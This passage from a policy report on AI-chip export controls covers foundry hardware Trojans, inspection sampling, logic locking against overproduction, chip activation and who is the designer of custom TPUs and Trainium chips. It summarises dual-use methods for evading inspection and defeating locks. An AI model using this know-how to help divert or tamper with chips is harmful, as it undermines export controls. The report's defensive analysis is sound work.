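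| Replaced cells found by Dorschel and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 30 | More than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |
| Pairs of different cells with matching vias | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The newer software found every replaced cell, but at 65 nanometers it raised many false alarms because it mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. The last row is more worrying because some cells with opposite functions have their vias in the same places. An inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, can look like a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The red team in 2023 had not chosen its replacements to exploit this.

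Dorschel and colleagues then designed Trojans out of such look-alike cells. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometer design, or three in a 65-nanometer one, made a small processor treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture these chips, and the Trojan had no trigger, so it was always active and anyone who tried a forbidden operation would have discovered it. Still, a firmware signature check also produces a yes-or-no result, which a similar swap might reverse.

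A chip designer can apply the remedy without the foundry's help, and it adds little to the chip's area or power use. When Dorschel and colleagues barred nine cell types from their 28-nanometer design, its area increased by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A foundry could still swap in one of the barred cells, but that cell would no longer closely resemble the one it replaced.

### From 28 nanometers to a GPU

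The smallest process in the imaging tests was 28 nanometers, and TSMC makes the H100 on a process several generations newer. Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alike cells will become more common as features shrink, but this is an informed guess based on only one 28-nanometer library.

Size is a more certain problem. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph 0.96 mm² of the 28-nanometer chip. The H100's die is roughly 800 mm², so the same equipment would take about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years. Finer features would need sharper images and more time, while a laboratory with many specialized microscopes could go much faster. If the newer software produced false alarms at the same rate as it did at 28 nanometers, a die of that size would also yield about 76,000 of them. Checking them at ten seconds each would take one person about 210 hours. A government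 could do this for one die of an important design.

Inspectors could save time by photographing only the root of trust, but they would miss changes elsewhere on the die, such as one that let the rest of the GPU start without authorization from the root of trust.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, by Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, describes a contest at 7 nanometers that used layouts instead of finished chips. In four teams, 23 designers tried to arrange layouts so that nobody could insert a Trojan, and three attackers then tried to insert one. The organizers told the attackers which parts held sensitive data, which a real foundry might have to work out. Even the highly optimized layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses, so a well-packed layout makes tampering harder but can't replace inspection of the chip.

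Software that searches design files for Trojans also struggles with large chips. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) hid Trojan-like patterns in circuits of realistic size, and leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them. Such software examines a design before fabrication, so it couldn't catch a foundry's later changes. But an accomplice at the designer, or at a supplier of circuit blocks, could plant a Trojan that the software misses, and the finished chip would then match the approved layout.

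Other tests leave the chip intact. Inspectors can compare its power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions with those of a "golden" chip, one known to be clean. According to Becker and colleagues, these comparisons typically miss a Trojan that is more than three or four orders of magnitude smaller than the chip. On an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, a Trojan of several million transistors could go unnoticed, and A2 needs only a handful. If the foundry altered the mask, there may be no golden chip to compare with. Researchers are working on tests that don't need one, such as the electromagnetic method in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026). X-rays can also image a chip's circuits, but Dorschel and colleagues note that the sharpest X-ray methods need a particle accelerator.

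### How many chips to open

Suppose that a share *f* of the chips carries a change, and that an inspection detects it in an altered chip with probability *p*. A chip picked at random then reveals the tampering with probability *fp*. If the inspections are independent, the chance that *n* chips reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − *fp*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 1% of chips altered, a perfect inspection and 300 samples, this gives 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. The number of samples needed for 95% confidence rises quickly if the altered share is smaller or the inspection is worse:

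| Share of chips altered | Chance of detection in an altered chip | Samples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 100% (altered mask) | 50% | 5 |
| 100% (altered mask) | 100% | 1 |

The figure of five samples is too optimistic, because inspections of chips from the same altered mask are not independent. Dust that hides the change on one die probably won't hide it on the next, but two cells that look alike will look alike on every die. Suppose that a method always detects half of the changes a foundry might make and never detects the other half. Opening one chip gives a 50% chance of discovery, and opening a thousand still gives 50%. A foundry that knew the method could avoid discovery by choosing a change from the undetectable half.

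To detect an altered mask, inspectors need only a few chips but a very high probability *p* of spotting the change in each one. They should spend their money on sharper images and on methods that reveal doping, and the designer should avoid cells that look alike. Better software can also help. Dorschel and colleagues used it to find the three changes previously missed at 28 nanometers, without new chips.

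If a foundry altered only a few wafers, inspectors would have to check many chips to find the change. Photographing 300 whole GPU dies at 30,000 hours each would take 9 million hours, or about 1,000 microscopes running for a year. Inspectors would need a faster test, even if it was less reliable. Electrical comparisons are more promising here than when the mask is altered, because most of the chips are clean and an altered one might stand out. Natural differences between chips could still hide a very small Trojan.

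The formula also assumes random samples. If the foundry can choose which chips to hand over, it will choose clean ones, so the result depends on who has the right to take samples. And no sample will include extra chips that the foundry never declared.

### A company, a government or an employee

TSMC as a company has little to gain from tampering. It depends on customers who trust it with their most valuable designs, and a smuggler could hardly offer enough to make up for losing Nvidia's business. An altered mask would also leave lasting evidence in every chip sold. Private laboratories do examine AI chips, and TechInsights found TSMC's silicon inside Huawei's processors without TSMC's help, though recognizing a familiar die is far easier than spotting two swapped cells.

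A government could override these commercial reasons by giving the company an order it could neither refuse nor reveal. Taiwan has no obvious reason to help smugglers supply China, but that would change if China took control of the island. China, in turn, might worry about American tampering, because the United States has great influence over both Nvidia and TSMC. Under an agreement that limited both countries' AI chips, China would want proof that the chips contained no hidden American circuits. TSMC's reputation would be poor evidence of that, because China would be suspicious of the American government.

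A bribed or threatened employee has different incentives from the company, which would suffer most of the harm if the tampering were exposed. Dorschel and colleagues think that one person with access to the files could swap cells, and that normal production would carry the change into the finished chips. They recommend authenticated layout files, strict access controls and logs of every change, all of which Nvidia could require by contract.

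The employee would still need to know which cells to change, so an accomplice at the designer would be valuable. Rekhi and colleagues also warn that chips with Trojans could reach the market if someone compromised the testing stage. An employee who edited the layout file would alter every chip, so a close inspection of a few dies would have a fair chance of exposing the change. A foundry acting under a government's orders could limit the change to selected wafers and falsify the logs, and opening a few dies would probably not be enough to detect it.

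## Locking chips so that a foundry cannot sell extras

A foundry can help a smuggler without altering any circuits. It can overproduce, using the genuine masks to print more dies than the designer ordered, and leave the extras out of its reports. Opening and imaging the declared chips can't reveal this, because they are exactly what the designer ordered. Since at least 2007, researchers have been designing locks that would keep extra chips from working until the designer unlocked them.

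### What 100 hidden wafers would yield

Suppose a fab prints 100 wafers of a large GPU that nobody ordered. If each wafer holds about 60 dies of that size and 70% of them work, the result is

100 × 60 × 0.70 = 4,200

working dies, or enough for 525 servers with eight GPUs each. The foundry might not even need extra wafers. On an honest order of 10,000 wafers, or 600,000 dies, it could hide the same 4,200 by reporting that 69.3% of the dies worked instead of 70%.

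A leak of 4,200 chips is equal to less than 1% of the estimated 450,000 that smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025. It is even smaller compared with the roughly three million dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, which apparently ordered them under false pretenses. But at $30,000 per finished GPU, the 4,200 chips would be worth $126 million.

A bare die can't do any work, so the sellers would still need several things:

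- *Memory.* If each GPU takes six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, they need 25,200 stacks. Any of Nvidia's three memory suppliers would probably notice an order that size from an unfamiliar buyer.
- *Advanced packaging.* TSMC has its own packaging lines. A few corrupt employees at the fab would need accomplices there or at a company such as Amkor.
- *Firmware.* Nvidia's signature on a firmware file shows who wrote it, not which chip may run it. Extra GPUs could therefore probably run copies of the genuine files, once somebody had set their fuses.
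- *A certificate.* Nvidia issues one for each chip, so it can withhold this from the extras unless someone at the test site misuses the signing equipment.

A GPU without a certificate can't attest, but a company in Shenzhen that wants to train a model doesn't need to prove anything to Nvidia. The GPU will compute just as fast without a certificate unless something in the chip stops it. An uncertified GPU is also easier to miss than a smuggled one. Somebody may investigate when a declared chip stops responding to location checks, but an uncertified chip was never on the list of chips to check.

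*ICtoken* (2024), a proposal to track chips from owner to owner with digital tokens, also distinguishes recording from locking. Overproduced chips would be missing from the designer's account, so nobody could sell them under the original brand. To stop them from working under another brand, the scheme relies on active metering, which keeps each chip locked until the designer activates it.

### One added gate

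Most of the proposed locks use logic locking, which adds circuits that make a chip work correctly only after it receives a secret key. The simplest version adds a single gate. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs, *a* and *b*, are 1. The designer feeds that output and a key bit *k* into an XOR gate, so the new output is (*a* AND *b*) ⊕ *k*.

| *a* | *b* | Correct output | Output if *k* = 0 | Output if *k* = 1 |
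|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the key bit is 0, the circuit behaves as before. If it is 1, every answer is wrong.

Anyone who sees an added XOR gate on its own can guess that the right key bit is 0. To vary the pattern, the designer can replace the AND gate with its opposite, a NAND gate, which makes the right bit 1. Design software then merges the added gates into the surrounding circuit. Adding 128 gates creates 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys, far too many to try one by one.

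The designer writes the key into the chip's memory after fabrication, so an extra die without the key produces wrong outputs. But according to *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (2022), the foundry can reconstruct the complete list of gates and connections from the mask data. The lock therefore has to keep a key of a few dozen or a few hundred bits secret from a company that has the rest of the design.

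### Activating chips one at a time

All chips from the same masks normally have the same locking key, so anyone who learned it could unlock every extra. *EPIC* (2008), short for Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits, addressed this by giving each chip its own activation message. In a corrected version from 2010, activation works as follows:

1. When the chip first powers up, it uses a source of randomness to make its own pair of keys, one private and one public, and stores them in fuses.
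2. The designer encrypts the common locking key with that chip's public key and signs the result.
3. The chip checks the signature against the designer's public key, which is part of its circuits.
4. The chip decrypts the locking key with its private key and starts to work.

The message is useless to other chips because they don't have the private key that decrypts it. The designer has to produce a message for each chip, so it knows how many chips it has activated. Engineers call this hardware metering. (In writing on AI governance, "metering" often means counting a chip's computations instead.) According to *Microchip fingerprints used to lock out chip pirates* (2008), a related method from October 2007 could also check chips online while they ran, and enable or disable them.

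Doubts about EPIC arose almost at once. In a mailing-list post that March, *Unique locks on microchips could reduce hardware piracy*, Koontz (2008) observed that the scheme seemed to assume the pirate was outside the design tools, the fab and the test site, which are where overproduction would happen.

A year later, other researchers found a flaw in the exchange of messages between foundry and designer. According to *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017), an attacker who intercepted the messages could use the flaw to overproduce the chip. The 2010 version fixed the flaw.

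Testing created a more lasting problem. A locked chip fails its factory tests, so under EPIC the designer had to unlock chips at or near the fab before anyone knew whether they worked. *Protecting Integrated Circuits from Piracy with Test-aware Logic Locking*, by Plaza and EPIC co-inventor Markov, showed why this was risky. Their software used only test data and a simulation of the locked circuit to improve random guesses until it typically found a correct key. They concluded that chips should not be activated at the fab, and they designed a lock that lets a chip pass its tests with any key but work properly in ordinary use only with the right one. *COMA* (2019) instead uses a key that works for testing but not for later activation.

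Either method would suit the way companies make AI chips. TSMC could fabricate the dies, Amkor could test them while they were still locked, and Nvidia could activate them afterward from California. A GPU stolen from the test floor would then be worthless too.

### The attack of 2015 and the locks that followed

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, described an attack that needs the locked design and one working chip. A foundry already has the design and can buy the chip once it is on sale. The attack uses a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver finds inputs for which different keys would produce different outputs, and the working chip's outputs then rule out wrong keys, often many at a time. Subramanyan and colleagues tested the attack on six locking methods from earlier research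 and found all of them vulnerable. They recovered the original function of 418 of 441 locked circuits, or 95%.

Researchers responded with locks such as SARLock and Anti-SAT. As *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) explains, a wrong key in these designs causes an error on only one input pattern. Each test therefore rules out very few keys, and the attack takes too long to be practical.

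A chip with the wrong key now gives the right answer nearly every time. If the locked circuit takes 64 bits of input and runs 1.7 billion times a second on random data, a wrong key would cause an error about once every 340 years. Even a GPU with 10,000 copies of the circuit would make only one error about every 13 days. That might be unacceptable to a bank, but it would barely affect many AI workloads. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, cite a finding that removing a quarter of the layers from the language model Llama2-13B only slightly reduced its performance. To stop overproduced AI chips from being useful, a lock has to cause frequent and serious errors, but those errors make the lock easier to break with the 2015 attack.

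One later family of locks removes part of the circuit's function and restores it only when the right key is present. Its inventors proved that it resisted attacks based on feeding inputs to a working chip and observing the outputs, but the proofs didn't cover attacks that study the circuit's structure. In *Does logic locking work with EDA tools?*, Han, Yasin and Rajendran broke every lock in the family, including those that nobody had broken before, by exploiting the way standard design software arranges circuits. Another lock, CAS-Lock, turned out to open with a key of all zeros or all ones.

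Researchers were still breaking and repairing locks in 2026. SCONE, a lock from 2025, adds *m* encoded inputs to a circuit with *n* inputs. Its designers expected this to raise the number of input combinations from 2<sup>*n*</sup> to 2<sup>*n*+*m*</sup>. In *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of valid combinations stays at 2<sup>*n*</sup>, because the extra inputs are fixed functions of the original ones. When the encoder was part of the chip, they recovered its hidden rule in every circuit they tried, including a small commercial processor core. They also proposed a repair that resisted the attacks they tested.

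Machine learning has made these locks easier to break. Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, report that attacks needing only the locked design now dominate the research. One of these, MuxLink, targets locks that use the key to choose between a real wire and a decoy, and predicts which wire is real with up to 100% accuracy on some of the best locks of this kind. Such attacks let a foundry start as soon as it has the design, long before anyone can buy a working chip.

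Karn and colleagues propose a lock that encrypts a description of the gates and adds a second circuit to correct the output. The lock did better than earlier ones against attacks that use only the design, but they did not test it against an attacker who also has a working chip.

Most of these experiments used standard test circuits far smaller than a GPU, which leaves some doubt about how the attacks would perform on a real product. However, an attacker would have to analyze only the locked parts.

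### Reading the key from a working chip

An attacker can also skip the analysis and read the key. Rahman, Tajik and colleagues, in *The Key is Left under the Mat*, recovered the entire key from a 28-nanometer chip by shining a laser through its back and measuring the reflected light. Secure memory did not protect the key, because a locked chip has to copy the key out of that memory and keep it next to the locked gates to work. The equipment rents for a couple of hundred dollars per hour.

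An attacker can sometimes unlock a chip after reading only part of its key. In *CLAP Attack*, optical probing fully revealed 60.6% of the key bits and narrowed down another 10.3%. A SAT solver then found the rest in under 30 minutes. Together, the two methods opened all four kinds of lock tested.

Leading AI chips have much finer features than a 28-nanometer chip, which should make the key harder to read with light. But a foundry has some of the best laboratories for examining chips and knows from the layout where to look. If all the chips share a locking key, the foundry needs to read it from only one of them.

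A foundry that stole the common key still could not unlock extra EPIC chips without also changing them, because an EPIC chip accepts the key only inside a message that the designer has signed. Engels, Hoffmann and Paar (2022) point out in *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking* that researchers usually count an attack on a lock as successful once it finds the common key.

### Why no lock so far would stop a determined foundry

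Engels and colleagues argue that a foundry could defeat these locks for far less than the cost of a new set of masks. Every lock that gives each chip its own activation message depends on a source of randomness that the foundry builds into the chip. With the tools it already uses to repair faulty masks, the foundry could disable the randomness for the lock alone. All later chips would then have the same identity, and one genuine activation message would work on all of them. The foundry could also disable the signature check.

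A foundry could finish the designer's order before altering the masks, so it would never have to deliver an altered chip to the designer. Inspectors who randomly sampled the designer's deliveries would then find no alterations, however good their microscopes were. They would have to get hold of one of the extra chips, perhaps by buying GPUs on the black market in Shenzhen.

*TAAL* (2019) reaches a similar result with hardware Trojans. It describes three kinds that leak the key and concludes that they defeat any lock that keeps its key in tamper-proof memory.

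None of this proves that a foundry-proof lock is impossible. Engels and colleagues analyzed the attacks without actually altering a mask, and they conclude only that current kinds of lock will "most likely" never stop a determined adversary. But future locks will probably have the same weakness, because a lock is a circuit and the foundry can print a slightly different circuit instead.

Plaza and Markov largely accept this. They write that there is "hardly an effective defence" against someone who can reverse-engineer, copy and alter any chip. They argue that a scheme like EPIC is meant to make piracy unprofitable, and that even modest extra costs can do this because profit margins in the chip business are low. That argument works for a cheap chip but is weak for AI accelerators, because a gang that expected to get $126 million of GPUs could afford to spend several million on an attack.

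A better argument for locks is that they stop weaker attackers. Engels and colleagues say that logic locking would stop most rogue employees acting alone, who might be able to divert wafers but not also edit masks and probe chips. They accept that major foundries are unlikely to risk their reputations on piracy, and worry more about the many smaller ones. Since the most advanced AI chips come from only a few large foundries, the most likely overproducers are dishonest employees or a foundry under orders from its government. A lock would help against the employees, but a government could assemble everyone needed to defeat it.

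### From research to products

Plaza and Markov report that the major makers of chip-design software began exploring locking as a business in late 2013. Shamsi, Li and colleagues, who included staff from the US military research agency DARPA and the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, later described logic locking as one of several techniques still under research. No leading AI chip is publicly known to use it to prevent overproduction, though companies might keep such a lock secret. Engels and colleagues complain that researchers know little about what the industry does or needs.

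In the closest recent work on AI hardware, Li and colleagues designed an accelerator that holds a secret key, and altered AI models so that they run properly only on a chip with that key. A lock with 7,168 key bits added less than 0.1% to the computation. The lock protects a model's owner from theft, but an overproduced accelerator without the key could still run any unlocked model. The design also assumes that nobody can read the key from the chip.

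Locking the wrong part of a chip could make it less secure. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* applied three kinds of lock to encryption circuits and found that a single malicious locking key could expose more than 70% of an encryption key. An attacker who also controlled the circuit's other inputs could obtain the entire encryption key. Designers should therefore be very careful about locking the root of trust, because a leak there could expose the device key.

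### What activation could do for a mandate

A regulator mainly wants to know how many chips are made, and Nvidia could probably count them without hiding keys among XOR gates. A GPU's root of trust already rejects unsigned firmware. It could also block the rest of the chip from starting until it received a message signed by Nvidia that named that chip's device key. The chip would need only Nvidia's public key to check the message, so the foundry would have no shared secret to steal. Petrie's off-switches apply the same principle in thousands of places across the die, so a dishonest foundry would have to make many more changes to bypass them.

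With such a design, Nvidia no longer has to keep a secret from TSMC, but it still has to trust TSMC to build the checking circuit correctly. This is an improvement because a changed circuit remains as evidence in any altered chip an inspector finds, whereas attackers can steal a secret without leaving a trace.

The activation check would need to be in the chip's permanent startup code, which would require a new tape-out. If Nvidia instead added the check to an existing GPU through a firmware update, extra chips straight from the fab would still accept the older firmware without it, because their fuses would be blank.

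Activation would let a government limit supply without any authority over the fab. If each activation message needed a regulator's signature as well as the designer's, the regulator could approve 100,000 GPUs and refuse the next one, and TSMC would only have to change the circuit it prints. Without the regulator's signature, the limit would depend on the designer's honesty, because the designer could activate extra GPUs and sell them secretly. A lying customer like Sophgo would pose the same problem, since it would hold the activation keys for its own chips.

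A thief who obtained the signing keys could activate any number of extra chips, and if every copy of the keys were lost, new chips would leave the factory permanently locked. Petrie suggests protecting the keys that license his off-switches by keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to approve each use, and giving different batches of chips different keys. These precautions would work equally well for activation keys.

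Activation happens once, so it would not restrain an owner as an expiring license does. A GPU that Nvidia activated could still end up in Shenzhen and work there. Activation would, however, make location records more complete. If chips can't run until they are recorded, the only working GPUs missing from the records would be those whose lock somebody has defeated.

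## Custom chips with more than one designer

Location checks, firmware limits and activation all rely on the chip's designer, which for an Nvidia GPU is clearly Nvidia. But Google, Amazon and several other companies run AI on custom chips that they develop with outside partners. One company may decide what the chip does while another produces the layout, orders the wafers and arranges the testing. If a mandate applied to "the designer", each company could claim that the term meant the other.

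### Google's partners

Google's AI chips are called tensor processing units, or TPUs. Broadcom, an American chip company, was Google's only outside design partner for about ten years, until the Taiwanese company MediaTek joined the program. The eighth generation, which Google announced in April 2026, consists of the TPU 8t for training AI models and the TPU 8i for running them. TSMC makes both. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* reports that Broadcom handles the design of the 8t and that MediaTek is understood to handle the 8i. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) gives the same split, also as unconfirmed. The market research firm TrendForce linked MediaTek to shipments of the 8t as well, so the two companies' roles may overlap.

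MediaTek has not named its customer, which is reportedly Google (Taipei Times, 2026). MediaTek's first AI accelerator started shipping in September, and a second should reach high-volume production in early 2028 (Reuters, *Chip designer MediaTek says AI demand growth will continue ‘for sure’*, 2026).

Google describes the chips as its own work. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* credits only one design partner, Google DeepMind, which is its own AI laboratory. Google engineers presented both chips at an engineering conference in August, and ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers the presentation, mentions neither Broadcom nor MediaTek.

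These descriptions are compatible because "design" covers several jobs. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Google mainly designed the TPUs up to the fifth generation, and Broadcom did varying amounts of the later work of turning a circuit description into a layout. TechPowerUp's *Google Teams up with MediaTek for Next-Generation TPU v7 Design* reported in 2025 that Broadcom helps develop the core of the chip, but that in the MediaTek project Google would lead the core design and MediaTek would handle the circuits that move data on and off the chip. MediaTek was expected at the time to start with the seventh generation but apparently started with the eighth, so the reported division of labor may also be out of date.

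The TPU 8i also has its computing circuits and its input and output circuits on separate pieces of silicon, called dies, which are joined during packaging. If MediaTek designed one die and Google the other, the chip would have two designers even under the narrowest definition of "designer".

In July 2026 Google added another design partner by signing an agreement with Marvell, also an American chip company, for custom chips that work alongside TPUs, including accelerators for running AI models. Tech Wire Asia (2026) notes that the agreement does not identify which TPU generations will use them. Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026) discloses that Google also received the right to buy about 59 million Marvell shares at $206.58 each, or $12.2 billion in total. Nearly all of that right becomes available in 240 equal portions, one for each $500 million of custom products Google buys. Google would have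 to spend $120 billion to earn the whole amount, and could by then be a large shareholder in Marvell.

Liu (2026) reports in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* that Google is using several vendors for the tenth generation of its TPU. AMD is also rumored to be involved, which neither company has explained (DIGITIMES's *Google TPU戰線展開 聯發科、超微、博通或許「並不互斥」* (2026)). A rule that assigned responsibility by naming Google's partner would need rewriting every generation.

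### Amazon and the others

Amazon's Trainium chips come from Annapurna Labs, a chip design company that Amazon bought in 2015. IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* describes Annapurna's chips as designed internally, but according to TrendForce, Amazon developed the third generation jointly with Marvell and Alchip, a Taiwanese design-services company. These accounts can both be right. Trainium4, which Amazon still described as upcoming in December 2026, may not involve the same two partners.

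Amazon's Trainium4 will use NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's system for connecting other companies' chips to its high-speed links. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* explains that the system includes a chiplet, a small die that a custom-chip designer can put in the same package as its own. So an Amazon chip could contain silicon that Nvidia designed, and Amazon might be unable to change it.

OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would design its own accelerators and Broadcom would help develop and deploy them. Meta has worked with Broadcom on its MTIA chips. It is less clear who has worked with Microsoft on its Maia chips, since press reports have named Marvell, Broadcom and the Taiwanese company Global Unichip at different times. According to heise online, Broadcom is involved in AI accelerators for all the big cloud companies, which would make it the industry's most widely shared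 design partner.

### Who does each task

Nvidia either does the work behind a governance feature itself or hires the company that does. With a custom chip, the work divides roughly like this:

| Task | Who usually does it | What a contract may leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The cloud company | How much of the core the partner developed |
| Root-of-trust block | The cloud company, or a licensor of circuit blocks | Who may change the block to fit the chip |
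| Physical layout | Mostly the design partner | Who must check the layout against the agreed circuits |
| Tape-out | The design partner | Whether the cloud company approves the final files or can keep a copy |
| Foundry order | Often the design partner | Who can demand wafer counts and records from the foundry |
| Key loading | A packaging and test house | Who supervises it, signs the certificates and keeps the logs |
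| Firmware signing | Probably the cloud company | Who signs firmware for blocks that the partner supplied |
| Sale or export | The partner delivers to the cloud company, which uses, moves or sells the chips | Where the chips change hands, and so who exports them |

The companies publish very little about key loading and firmware signing, so those two rows are partly guesswork. A cloud company has good reason to keep the signing key, because it runs the chips and has to repair their firmware for years. Either the cloud company or its partner could handle key loading. The partner usually deals with the test house, but Google has made its own root-of-trust chips since before MediaTek joined and may well insist on its own certificates.

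The evidence on foundry orders is better. Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026) states that Broadcom will "develop and supply" future TPUs, which suggests that Google buys finished chips from it. MediaTek expected the first shipments of its accelerator to bring in $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter, far more than a plausible fee for design work alone. It also reportedly reserved 20,000 wafers' worth of TSMC's CoWoS packaging for the TPU program, and its board approved $5 billion to secure supplies. MediaTek lists "design, integration, and supply chain execution" among its strengths.

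A purchase order may not show who has influence over the fab. Participants in a discussion on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, disagreed about whether Google or Broadcom held the relationship with TSMC. Forum posts are weak evidence, but if people who know the industry well could not settle the question from outside, a regulator that saw only purchase orders might not be able to either. Jon Peddie Research describes Google as keeping control of the architecture while MediaTek coordinates manufacturing.

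If Broadcom held the layout of a Google TPU and had hired the test house, Google would need permission from both Broadcom and the factory to compare a finished chip with its layout or to audit the test floor. Nvidia needs only the factory's permission to do the same for its own chips. The company with the most control over a custom chip's firmware can therefore need another company's permission to get evidence about the silicon.

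### Testing the phrase "also designs"

The June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act exempts a person that fabricates a chip from the mechanism requirements unless that person "also designs" it, so the phrase matters only for companies that fabricate chips. Designing a chip doesn't by itself make anyone responsible for meeting the requirements, because the duty begins with export.

Google doesn't fabricate TPUs, so it can't use the exemption. If it ships them to its own data center in another country, it is an obvious candidate for the duty, even if Broadcom did most of the layout. A lawyer might argue that paying TSMC to make a chip counts as fabricating it, but Google still couldn't use the exemption, because it also designs TPUs.

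Google's design partners, Broadcom and MediaTek, can't use the exemption for TPUs either. Whether they have a duty probably depends on the delivery terms. If MediaTek sent finished chips from Taiwan straight to a Google site in Singapore, MediaTek might be the reexporter. If Google took delivery in Taiwan and arranged the shipping, the duty could be Google's. The two companies could therefore shift the duty by changing a delivery clause, without changing the chip.

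A company that licenses out a root-of-trust circuit block has designed part of the chip but doesn't fabricate or ship it. Under the draft, Commerce has no clear reason to hold that company responsible for the mechanism, even though it could be the only one able to fix a flaw in the block. Nvidia's chiplet in Trainium4 raises a related problem, because a chiplet that only moves data is unlikely to be a covered product by itself but would be exported inside one.

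The wording matters for foundries because their exemption depends on what counts as designing. TSMC supplies the standard cells that fill much of a customer's layout, and someone could call that designing. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would make TSMC a designer of nearly every chip it makes and leave the exemption covering almost nothing. The answer is less clear when a foundry's own engineers lay out a chip to a customer's specification. They would be doing for the customer what Broadcom does for Google, and the foundry could plausibly lose its exemption for that chip.

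A foundry could easily avoid this by doing design work through an affiliate. TSMC is the largest shareholder in Global Unichip, which lays out chips for other companies. The exemption refers to a "person", and an affiliated company is normally a separate legal person, so Global Unichip's design work would not make TSMC a designer. A foundry that did the same work in-house would be worse off than one that used an affiliate, even if the engineers and the chip were identical. Commerce could prevent this by treating companies under common control as one, but a minority shareholding might still fall outside such a rule.

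Packaging could involve another foundry. MediaTek offers its customers Intel's EMIB-T packaging as an alternative to TSMC's CoWoS. EMIB-T should enter volume production in 2028. If packaging counts as fabrication, Intel would be exempt for chips MediaTek designed.

Commerce's power to request information under the House amendment avoids most of these disputes, because Commerce could ask both Broadcom and Google who loaded the keys without first deciding which was the designer. But their answers would not settle who has to fix a problem.

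### Chips that nobody buys

A company that sends its chips from the United States to its own site abroad is exporting them, even without a sale. But a sale gives a regulator a convenient place to check, because the seller knows the buyer's name, can refuse the order, and can require a location tool, as Nvidia now does with foreign neoclouds. When Google ships TPUs to itself, there is no outside buyer who could be vetted or who might notice a discrepancy.

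Some moves may not count as transfers. Shipping a TPU from Taiwan to Singapore can be a reexport because it crosses a border. If Google later moves the TPU to another Google building in Singapore, neither the user nor the use has changed, so this is probably not an in-country transfer. A rule that required checks only at transfer would not cover that second move.

For these chips, Commerce could accept the company's own periodic statement if the company keeps secure control of the chips and does any repairs itself or supervises them directly. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can probably meet that standard in their own data centers. A cloud company might not meet it if it leases space in someone else's building and lets the landlord's technicians replace broken parts.

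The weakness is that the company would be checking itself, since it may have designed the chip, signed its firmware and recorded its location. An outside auditor would help more here than with an Nvidia GPU, whose seller and owner at least have separate records. But a cloud company has little reason to smuggle its own chips, and a thief would find a TPU harder to use than a GPU. TPUs depend on Google's own software and network, which connects up to 9,600 TPU 8t chips in one cluster.

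Renting out chips doesn't change who holds them. Meta has agreed to rent TPUs, in a deal estimated at 500,000 to 800,000 chips by 2027 if early tests go well, but Google can keep custody of those chips. From 2027, the AI company Anthropic will have access "through Broadcom" to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, but Broadcom's filing doesn't specify who will own or run the machines. A regulator would need the underlying contracts to know whose statement to ask for.

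Actual sales are also growing. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported that Google was selling physical TPUs to several companies by November 2025. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports that Amazon will start in late 2027, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, described a multibillion-dollar business. The basic requirement of the Chip Security Act could take effect at about the same time.

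Amazon would then need a way to recognize a Trainium outside its own data centers. A chip built for a single owner may not have a device key and certificate that outsiders can check, since its owner already knows where it is. Amazon could add them to a generation that lacks them before the sale, but only if the chip has suitable fuses or other protected storage. Otherwise it would have to rely on audits until a new tape-out.

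### Choosing who answers for the chip

A careless test house in Taiwan could leak the keys for a batch of custom chips, and a smuggler could use them to hide the diversion of chips that a cloud company sold in Malaysia. If the design partner hired the test house, the cloud company wrote the location firmware, and a server maker shipped the machines, each would have done its own job and could blame another.

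Commerce could require each chip model to have one named firm accountable for it before export. In this example, that firm would probably be the cloud company, which would be responsible for the leaked keys even though its partner hired the test house. This would give the cloud company a strong reason to demand audits and key-loading logs in its next contract. Nvidia would be in the same position if Amkor leaked its keys.

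European product law already works somewhat like this. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a company that has a product designed or made by others and markets it under its own name counts as the manufacturer, so it usually doesn't matter who designed the circuits. This definition fits a Trainium sold to a customer much better than a TPU that Google never puts on the market, so a chip rule would also need to cover companies that have chips made for their own use.

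If companies have to name only one firm, they may choose a convenient one, such as a small subsidiary with no money and no access to the chip's layout. Commerce would have to require that the named firm be able to update the firmware, revoke certificates and obtain records from every contractor.

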